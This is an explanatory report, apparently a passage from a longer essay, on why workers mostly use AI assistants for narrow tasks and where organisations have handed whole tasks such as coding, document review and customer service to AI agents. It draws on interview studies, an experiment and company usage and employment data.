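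The studies also provide little evidence of what people do when the tool gets much better. Most measured the use of office assistants and chatbots between late 2023 and early 2025, before agents were common in offices. To tell whether people's usage reflects habit or a sensible choice, researchers would need to follow the same users, including those who had given up on the tool, through a major improvement.

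## What workers say about why they keep to searching, summarising and drafting

Usage records show how often people use an AI assistant, but not why they don't use it for more kinds of tasks. Researchers have to talk to users or watch them work to find that out, and four recent studies did so with a total of 55 people. All were regular users, so the studies explain why they keep to a few tasks, but not why other people avoid AI.

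People's explanations of their own habits can be wrong. Someone who stopped exploring a chatbot after a month may believe that she considered every possible use. The reason a worker gives is therefore more convincing if researchers saw it affect what the worker did, or if a different kind of evidence supports it.

The reasons are easier to compare when applied to the same task. Maya, a hypothetical account manager at a marketing agency, writes a monthly report for a client that owns a chain of garden centres. She collects 40 figures from the client's advertising accounts and sales system, explains why they changed, and recommends how to spend next month's budget. This takes her four hours. She uses a chatbot to summarise trade articles and polish her paragraphs, but she has never asked it to produce the report.

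### Background that nobody wrote down

In May, the garden centres' online sales fell. The marketing director told Maya on the phone that the client's warehouse had closed for a week. Maya also knows that the least successful advert was the director's own idea, so she needs to criticise it tactfully. Neither fact is in any file, so an AI system with only the figures might well bluntly blame the adverts.

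Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. They chose the 15 from 235 volunteers, partly because they used AI often. The radiologist said that Gemini sometimes suggested children's diseases when the patient was a middle-aged man. A research analyst looking for doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine kept getting physicists, because they also had "Dr" before their names.

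People adapted by asking for things that required little background. Some asked for a rough starting point. The analyst, for example, requested eight-sentence summaries and cut them to two or three sentences for a newsletter. Others kept to requests with many acceptable answers, such as ideas for a lesson.

In principle, Maya could type in everything she knows about the client. In *Generative AI at Work*, a conceptual paper without participants, Larsen-Ledet (2026) distinguishes two kinds of explaining. Productive articulation helps people think through their work, as when Maya realises what the report should recommend while describing the problem. Mundane articulation only supplies what a colleague would already know, such as which template to use. If Maya has to do a lot of mundane articulation every month, she may find it less tedious to write the report herself.

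Memory features can reduce this repetition. A physician in Moss and colleagues' study had stored hundreds of pages of personal writing in ChatGPT's memory. When a department asked for answers to interview questions, ChatGPT drafted answers that needed minimal changes. But stored information can go out of date or appear where it isn't relevant. A biologist mentioned a laboratory technique once, and ChatGPT kept recommending it when asked for new ideas.

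The evidence for this reason goes beyond self-report, because all 15 participants either demonstrated how they used AI or shared past work on screen. However, Moss and colleagues set out to study context, so they were more likely to notice problems with context than with office politics, for example.

### Forty figures to check

Suppose Maya does write down the background and asks an AI system for the whole report. Gathering the files and writing the instructions takes her 15 minutes. Checking 40 figures at two minutes each takes another 80. She then spends two hours correcting the explanations and rethinking the recommendations. The total is three hours and 35 minutes, so she saves only 25 minutes.

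For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 regular users of generative AI, 11 of whom used it daily or almost daily. They generally trusted it to improve text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply new facts, which is roughly the difference between polishing a paragraph and writing a report.

People may exaggerate how carefully they check AI output, since few would admit to passing on text they hadn't read. Klenk's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enacting Large Language Models at Work* (2026), is useful because he watched people work. He observed seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer for about an hour each in early summer 2025 and again about six weeks later, then interviewed them. Both times, they rarely accepted AI output without reviewing it, though they may have been more careful than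 usual because he was there.

One of the seven was preparing a monthly sales report, much like Maya's. This employee did the first steps by hand, gave the data analysis to AI, and later took it back because the results weren't good enough. AI also made it practical to add a new note to the report, two to four sentences long, explaining the main results. Someone who has just done the analysis can check such a note very quickly.

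Bick and colleagues' finding that few workers use AI to check documents for accuracy provides some outside support.

### Who answers for a mistake

If the report overstates sales and the client spends too much on adverts as a result, Maya will have to explain why. Blaming the AI would only suggest that she hadn't read her own report, and she might find its mistakes harder to explain than her own. Being responsible for those mistakes would discourage her from using AI for the report even if checking took no time and the AI made fewer mistakes than she does.

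Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, accounting and marketing between December 2024 and January 2025. An accountant said she still had to confirm AI's answers with senior staff or colleagues. One of Klenk's participants always finished texts personally, even after running them through two AI systems.

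People seem more relaxed when mistakes matter less. A web writer in Moss and colleagues' study said customers could ask for revisions but rarely did, and was content with output that was merely useful and informative. This contrast fits the idea that responsibility limits what people hand over to AI, as does Project NANDA's finding that most users would rather give high-stakes work to a junior colleague than to AI. But all this evidence is self-reported. A stronger test would compare people doing the same task with different degrees of responsibility for the result.

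### Company data and missing connections

The client's sales figures are confidential, and Maya's contract may forbid her to upload them. Even if she has permission, her chatbot has no connection to the sales system, so she has to export the files herself each month. Finding the right files and removing the customers' names is already a good part of the job.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews, mostly with managers, to describe how more than 20 large companies experimented with generative AI between 2023 and 2025. Many companies restricted ChatGPT at first, partly because they feared that confidential information their staff typed in would appear in answers to competitors.

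Workers also restrict their own use of AI. Klenk found that most of his participants routinely left out or anonymised sensitive information. But one of Meske and colleagues' participants, who had a background in psychology, pasted notes from diagnostic conversations into ChatGPT to help write reports.

Company restrictions are one of the better-supported reasons for narrow use, because they exist regardless of what workers say about them. The technology company that Brachman and colleagues studied had restricted some language models. Confidentiality may also help explain the low use of AI in clerical jobs. Xia and colleagues excluded people whose employers banned generative AI, so they probably heard less about rules than they otherwise would have.

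Giving staff access to company data doesn't automatically lead to deeper use. In April 2023, executives at an insurer that Armstrong and Shah call Lambda asked for a secure internal system, to be ready by 1 May, that staff could use with the company's own data. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial. But Armstrong and Shah conclude that when companies leave staff to find their own uses in this way, the value is hard to measure and the route to deeper use is unclear.

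### Colleagues who may think less of AI users

Maya worries that the client will recognise AI-generated writing and ask what the agency's fee is for. Some of Xia and colleagues' participants had similar concerns. A trainee solicitor avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues because she thought they looked down on it. A bid writer said she could easily tell when colleagues had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and teased them about it.

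People also had more positive reasons for removing signs of AI. They saw editing a generic draft to suit the company as proof of their own expertise. One participant fixed a colleague's spreadsheet formula with AI's help and didn't tell her he had used it. She thought he was a genius, and he liked being the person others came to for help.

People who hide their AI use are still using it, so hiding explains narrow use only indirectly. It may push them towards uses that are easy to hide. Maya can polish a paragraph without anyone noticing, but a whole report in an unfamiliar style might reveal that she used AI. Hiding also slows learning. If the colleague with the broken formula had known how the participant fixed it, she could have fixed her next one the same way.

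Some outside evidence suggests that people conceal their AI use. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people reported up to 40 percent less AI use for themselves than for others. Some of that gap could come from people overestimating what others do. But if people under-report their own use, surveys of workers will make AI use look narrower than it is.

### Work that nobody has time to redesign

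Maya's agency could make the report much easier to hand over by connecting an AI system to the advertising accounts and the client's sales system, agreeing on what counts as a sale, and setting up automatic checks of the totals. If this took 100 hours and cut the time Maya spends on each report from four hours to two, she would save 24 hours a year, and it would take more than four years to recover the setup time. If all 12 of the agency's account managers had a similar report, they would save 288 hours a year, and the agency would recover the time in about four months.

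The agency should therefore do the work, but Maya has no reason to do it alone. Her manager judges her on how well she looks after clients, and she would need other people's permission to change their systems. She can polish a paragraph without that work or permission.

Armstrong and Shah describe an engineering director, Mark, who began by asking ChatGPT to rewrite emails and summarise documents, then moved on to testing software and building part of an app. He learned much of this in his own time by watching videos and reading blogs. A company that relies on employees to teach themselves this way will get deeper use only from those who enjoy AI enough to make it a hobby.

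Companies can also decide centrally which work to redesign, but they have limited capacity. In 2023, staff at Lambda proposed more than 300 uses of generative AI, and the company selected around 30 to implement. Some of the rest were probably bad ideas, but an employee whose good idea wasn't selected would have had only the general-purpose chatbot.

In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, Copilot saved people time on email but not on meetings, which also suggests that workers can't easily redesign shared work alone.

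### Not knowing what else to ask for

Maya may never have considered using AI for the figures. She first used a chatbot to improve an email, so she thinks of it as a writing tool. One of Xia and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT only for text before learning it could also make images and analyse data. A software architect began using Copilot to test code after colleagues mentioned it at a weekly meeting. Before that, he said, it "hadn't occurred to me".

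People who know that AI can do a task may still not know how to ask for it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether prompts that made people reflect could help. They asked 297 people in the United States to write two professional briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about a client's move to hybrid working.

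For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen people had extra panels on their screens. After typing a request, they saw questions in the panels about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how much detail it needed. The panels then showed choices for how to approach the analysis, structure the brief and deal with likely problems. The other 144 people had an ordinary chatbot and document editor. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

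| | With panels for first brief | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Mental workload during first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on second brief | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Quality of instructions for second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Remembered first brief's topic three days later | 65% | 46% |

When an AI system scored the text without its formatting, people who had used the panels scored about 0.09 points higher on the first brief, on a four-point scale, and 0.07 points higher on the second. Human raters, who scored about a fifth of the briefs with their formatting, found advantages of more than 0.4 points on both. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but people who had used the panels scored higher under both methods.

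The second brief benefited, which suggests that people can learn to give AI better instructions from a single session. Yet those who had the panels rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, which may explain why few people teach themselves to work this way. A busy worker could easily drop a method that feels worse and takes longer before noticing that it improves her work.

Kewenig and colleagues didn't register the experiment's analysis plan in advance, and only 159 people returned for the memory test. The second brief came straight after the first, so the benefit may not last. The experiment measured how well people wrote with AI, not whether they used it for more kinds of task or handed over more of their work. Maya might write better instructions for the same paragraph and still do the rest of the report herself.

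### Why summaries and polished paragraphs get through

Most of these barriers hardly affect the two things Maya already uses a chatbot for.

| Barrier | Whole client report | Summary of a trade article | Polished paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing background | Depends on phone calls and client history | Most of it is in the article | Maya has already decided what to say |
| Checking | 40 figures from several sources | One source | She knows what she meant |
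| Blame for mistakes | Client could lose money | Low if only she reads it | Low, since she approves the wording |
| Company data | Requires confidential sales figures | The article is public | She can leave out the figures |
| Colleagues' opinions | Client may recognise AI writing | Nobody else sees it | Easy to hide |
| Redesign | Requires shared systems | None | None |
| Knowing what to ask | She has to plan the steps | Obvious | Obvious |

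Small uses can have the same problems. A summary may leave out the one paragraph that mattered to the client, and Maya will notice only if she reads the article. If she pastes in minutes of a confidential meeting, she breaks the same rule as she would by pasting in the sales figures. An engineer in Klenk's study went straight to the original text of technical standards because he needed the exact wording, so even a lookup can take too much work to check.

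### Barriers that better models can remove

A better model would make fewer mistakes, handle spreadsheets more reliably and prompt Maya for missing background before writing. Some of the complaints in these interviews may therefore already be out of date. Klenk's participants were using summer 2025 tools when they gave up on AI-generated documents and went back to making them by hand, so their experience is weak evidence about what later systems can do.

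How long checking takes depends partly on the tool's design. If each figure in Maya's report linked to the spreadsheet cell it came from, she might check it in 15 seconds instead of two minutes. Checking all 40 would then take 10 minutes instead of 80, even if the AI made as many mistakes. Greater accuracy alone might save her less time, because she would still have to check every figure until she had good reason to trust the system.

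Maya's agency and the client have to agree before a model can use the client's sales figures, and someone has to connect the systems. The agency also has to decide who is responsible when an AI-written report is wrong, tell staff they can be open about using AI, and give someone time to redesign the report. Some organisations have done enough of this to hand whole tasks over to AI.

Better models can only partly solve the problem of missing background. A better model can make good use of Maya's notes about the warehouse, but only if she writes them down. The agency could help by asking its account managers to record important phone calls, although some clients would object, and few people would want sensitive knowledge, such as how to flatter the marketing director, put in writing.

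### When narrow use is a sound choice

Maya would save only 25 minutes by handing the report to AI, and she would risk embarrassing herself in front of a client. She also learns about the client's business by working through the figures, which helps her answer questions in meetings. If she has tried handing it over and decided against it, she has used her judgement, and more training might not change her mind. People often assume instead that someone who uses AI only for small jobs has failed to learn what it can do.

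Some of the people in these studies seem to have made that kind of choice. The employee who prepared the monthly sales report tried AI for the analysis and rejected it, but kept using it for the explanatory note. One of Xia and colleagues' participants used AI mainly to search his company's internal information, and thought that learning about features he would never use would be "a massive waste of my time". He may well have been right about that tool, although he couldn't be sure about uses he hadn't heard of.

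The software architect, by contrast, had never thought of using AI to test code. A survey would record that neither he nor the employee with the sales report used AI for a particular task, but only the employee had a reason based on experience.

A sound choice can also become a poor one without the worker noticing. If Maya's software starts linking figures to their sources, the time she would save by handing over the report rises from 25 minutes to 95, but she will find out only if she tries again or somebody tells her. Her choice may also be wrong for the agency even if it suits her. The agency could save 288 hours a year by redesigning the report, but no single account manager has a good reason to do so.

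## Where whole tasks are handed to AI

Maya's agency has not redesigned its client reports, but some organisations have reorganised their work so that AI can do whole tasks. The idea of a general plateau of narrow use would still mostly hold unless the number of such organisations were large and growing. The most direct evidence comes from software companies' records of their own work. Employment figures and usage data cover many more workplaces but contain less detail about who does what.

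### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on an amended version of the filing. In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

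These two figures are consistent with engineers still writing code themselves. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. If Claude writes 90 percent of the new total, the engineer still writes 450 lines a day, more than before. Most of Claude's code would then add to the engineer's earlier output rather than replace it.

Other company records show more clearly how the work has changed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In an April staff survey, 20 percent said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). Anthropic concedes that more code is not necessarily better, but says it has seen no sign of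 falling quality.

Anthropic has a financial interest in these results, because investors will pay more for its shares if they believe Claude can do valuable work. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the employment report and its framing for this reason. But false statements in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so the figure for the share of code is probably accurate, though limited.

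### Why code suits handover

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an August 2026 report on its business customers, says software came first because the files give an agent clear context and tests make the agent's work easier to check. For example, a developer at an online shop might ask an agent to make the checkout accept Swiss francs. The agent can read how the checkout handles euros, write the change and run the shop's 500 automated tests in two minutes. If three tests fail, it can fix the code and run them again before the developer looks at anything. By contrast, Maya would have to check the 40 figures in her report by hand, which would take 80 minutes.

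Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. If nobody wrote a test for how Swiss prices are rounded, the agent could get the rounding wrong and still pass all 500 tests. The developer therefore still has to review the work, but can concentrate on what the tests don't cover.

Anthropic's staff also work under conditions that few accountants or grants officers share. They make the tool they use, and many of them can build any missing connection to the company's systems themselves. 凤凰网 reports that some employees feel constant pressure to work faster and do everything with Claude.

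Coding agents have spread well beyond Anthropic. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the survey of senior executives, those who regularly used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week. Claude Code users have chosen a tool for handing over programming, so their average doesn't describe all developers, but it does show that using AI takes up much of some people's working week.

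Use seems much lighter outside software. Claude Enterprise users who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Coding agents use a lot of computing power, so comparing spending would exaggerate the difference in how much work people hand over. Still, a company's programmers can use AI extensively while its other employees use it only for narrow purposes.

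### Fewer people in call centres

Companies can also hand customer service calls over to AI completely. Surveys of workers can miss this, as with the dental practice whose AI system answers the phone, but it might appear in employment data.

Global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of the workforce data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

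Eight declines in a row are unlikely to be chance, but they don't show that AI was the cause. Companies could have moved customers to ordinary websites and apps, or cut costs for reasons unrelated to AI. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell about 4 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine estimates that 30 to 45 percent of call-centre staff leave each year, so employers can reduce their workforce quickly by not replacing everyone who leaves.

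Demographic change, another possible cause, is too small to explain much of the decline so far. Women appear to hold most call-centre jobs, and official projections show their share of the workforce falling, but by only 0.8 percentage points between 2024 and 2034 (Contact Center Pipeline, 2025).

Comparing industries gives somewhat better evidence than following one industry over time. 이 (2026) reports in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* that Goldman Sachs found job growth had slowed most in industries highly exposed to AI automation, including call centres. However, Goldman Sachs dates the slowdown from the second half of 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and companies needed time to adopt such tools, so something else may have started the slowdown.

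### Continued hiring in the Philippines

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippines' outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. If AI were simply replacing call-centre workers, we would expect the Philippines to suffer early, because so many foreign companies send their customer service there.

That total covers information technology and business process management, which include much more than call centres, so it could rise while call-centre employment fell. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* says call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. But most of that period came before generative AI, and the figure is so close to the industry total that it may count the same people.

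Moving jobs abroad can also reduce global employment, even without AI. If an American company closes a call centre with 100 staff and opens a more efficient one in Manila with 90, the Philippines gains 90 jobs, but there are 10 fewer worldwide.

Companies can keep hiring even when AI has taken over some of their work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the offshore industry's growth (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Suppose a call centre handles 1,000 calls a day. It gives 300 easy ones to AI, lowers its prices, and wins new clients who bring the total to 1,400. AI still handles 300 calls, but staff now handle 1,100, so the centre needs more people.

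Call records would be much better evidence than headcounts. Researchers could compare centres that introduced AI at different times, and check how many calls it resolved without a person and whether employment fell afterwards. Until they do, customer service is a plausible case of task replacement, but we can't tell from the employment figures how much has taken place.

### Jobs that companies did not fill

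Companies may hand work to AI without dismissing the people who did it. In November 2026, Anthropic published *Working with AI*, a set of 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which has the same title as the earlier Microsoft study. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

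One company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. In Bick and colleagues' survey, few of the people who check documents use AI to do it, but a company with written rules and thousands of documents can afford to build and test a system.

Nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourcing of work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). A survey of the companies' own staff would miss this, since the people who used to do the work were employed elsewhere.

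These interviews show that handover happens outside software, but not how often. Anthropic chose its own customers to interview. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers wanted a wide range of companies, not a representative sample. Managers also described their hiring plans, and a company may blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway.

### Automation and augmentation in Claude

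Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task and gives little or no further input. In augmentation, the user works with Claude, for example by learning from it or improving a draft together.

The Index also covers the programming interface, or API, which lets a company's software send requests directly to Claude. For example, a shop's software could send every customer email to Claude for sorting without anybody typing a request.

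| Period | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | About 50% | – | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | Slightly more augmentation than before |

The API figure of 77 percent comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report, and the November chat figures come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The latest overall split comes from February data in a March report by Anthropic (2026). PPC Land reports that automation through the API fell sharply between November and February, but attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. The chat figures have hardly changed since November, so they don't show people handing over more of their work in chat.

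Anthropic also defines automation much more broadly than task replacement. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document", or asks for an edit and then for a more casual version. If Ruth had Claude polish a paragraph and then shorten it, that could count as automation, although she would still have to write the rest of the application. This helps explain why Anthropic's figures are so much higher than Google's for Gemini.

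API use is closer to handing over a whole task because often nobody is there to discuss the answer, but the AI may still do only one step. For example, a shop may use Claude to sort its emails while staff still answer every one.

The chat figures also leave out much of the growth in agents. The June report compares blog posts that people produced in different Claude products. The median conversation in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude also had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code even when the model was the same, so a better model doesn't fully explain the difference.

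Some of the difference may be due to the users. People who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably more technical than most, and they may have given it detailed instructions in advance or rewritten the post afterwards. But the comparison suggests that writing with AI doesn't have to take 13 rounds. Some of the narrow use in chat may come from the chat window, which encourages people to work one request at a time.

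### Heavy use among OpenAI's customers

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares companies by how many output tokens they generate per active user. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. In June 2026, "frontier firms" (the top 10 percent by this measure) generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), up from 2.6 times in January.

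OpenAI ranks firms by the same measure it uses to compare them, so the top group is bound to be ahead. How quickly the gap grew is more interesting. OpenAI also re-ranks the firms every month, so the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January.

Tokens per active user can be high even if most of a company's staff never use AI. Suppose two companies each have 500 employees. In one, ten developers generate 830,000 tokens each and nobody else uses AI. In the other, 400 people generate 100,000 each. The first company has 8.3 times as many tokens per active user, but the second generates almost five times as many tokens in total and has 40 times as many users.

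OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be very useful and a long one worthless. Agents also produce much more text than chatbots. In June, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generated 64 percent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers. If nine chatbot answers take 500 tokens each and one agent task takes 8,000, the agent produces 64 percent of the tokens from 10 percent of the requests. The token figure can be correct even if most people still mainly use chat.

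Agents seem to be spreading beyond engineering. Between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. These multiples don't measure the size of each group. A company could have gone from one user to 108 in its legal department and from 1,000 to 5,000 in engineering. Coding and operating computer systems still made up nearly three-quarters of messages to agents, whereas ChatGPT users most often asked for help with writing.

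Even at the frontier firms, only 21 percent of active users used plugins in a given week, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. Plugins can give an agent access to company data and tools, which many whole tasks require.

OpenAI sells the agents whose use it is measuring. Its announcement, *From assistance to execution* (2026), advises leaders on how to "narrow the frontier gap" and offers to compare customers' companies with the frontier firms. A manager who hears that her company is far behind may buy more AI, whether or not the frontier firms are getting better results. The usage data are still evidence that some companies use agents heavily, but they can't show that other companies should.

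### What companies have deployed and what they expect

Gartner has less reason to promote agents, although it sells advice on how to manage them. In its survey, 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents, which suggests that even limited use is uncommon. In another Gartner survey, 22 percent had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. That figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many organisations had handed whole tasks to agents in several departments.

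Other surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that more than half of businesses are deploying agents for multi-step work. The two companies may have surveyed different kinds of businesses or defined "agent" differently.

Gartner reports that more than 60 percent of organisations expect to deploy AI agents within two years. It also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control.

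Both forecasts could come true, since companies that begin 100 projects and cancel 45 still have 55. Many cancellations would suggest disappointment, but the remaining agents could still be doing substantial work. And even with 60 percent deployment, most employees might not have handed any work to an agent.

Forecasts by AI companies need the same caution. The Information reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of all code within three to six months. The 90 percent figure in Anthropic's filing is for September 2026, a year after that period ended, and covers only one company's code. He was right that AI would write most of the code in some workplaces, but too optimistic about how soon it would do so everywhere.

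### What the successful cases share

The clearest cases, coding and document review, have several things in common:

- The AI system can get what it needs from files or written rules, without relying on what someone remembers from a phone call.
- Somebody can check the result cheaply, often with automated tests or a fixed set of requirements.
- The same kind of task comes up often enough to repay the cost of setting up the system.
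- The organisation has changed people's jobs and given the system access to the tools it needs.

In Anthropic's interviews, companies said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. Similarly, the electric motor brought its largest gains once owners changed the layout of their factories.

This list may not be a reliable recipe, because it comes mostly from successes and some cancelled projects may also have met every condition. Researchers would need to compare successful and failed projects to learn which conditions matter most. Still, Gartner's reasons for expecting cancellations fit the list fairly well, since a task that is rare or hard to check is more likely to cost too much or create risks that nobody controls.

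The need to check AI's work can limit how much people hand over, even where all these conditions hold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they check some of the work without reading all of it.

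Ruth's quarterly report meets some of the conditions. The spending figures are in a spreadsheet, the funder's form has fixed fields, and a simple program could check that the totals agree. But she writes only four such reports a year for each funder, and the section on what the charity achieved depends on conversations with staff and families. The charity could sensibly hand over the financial tables long before the whole report.
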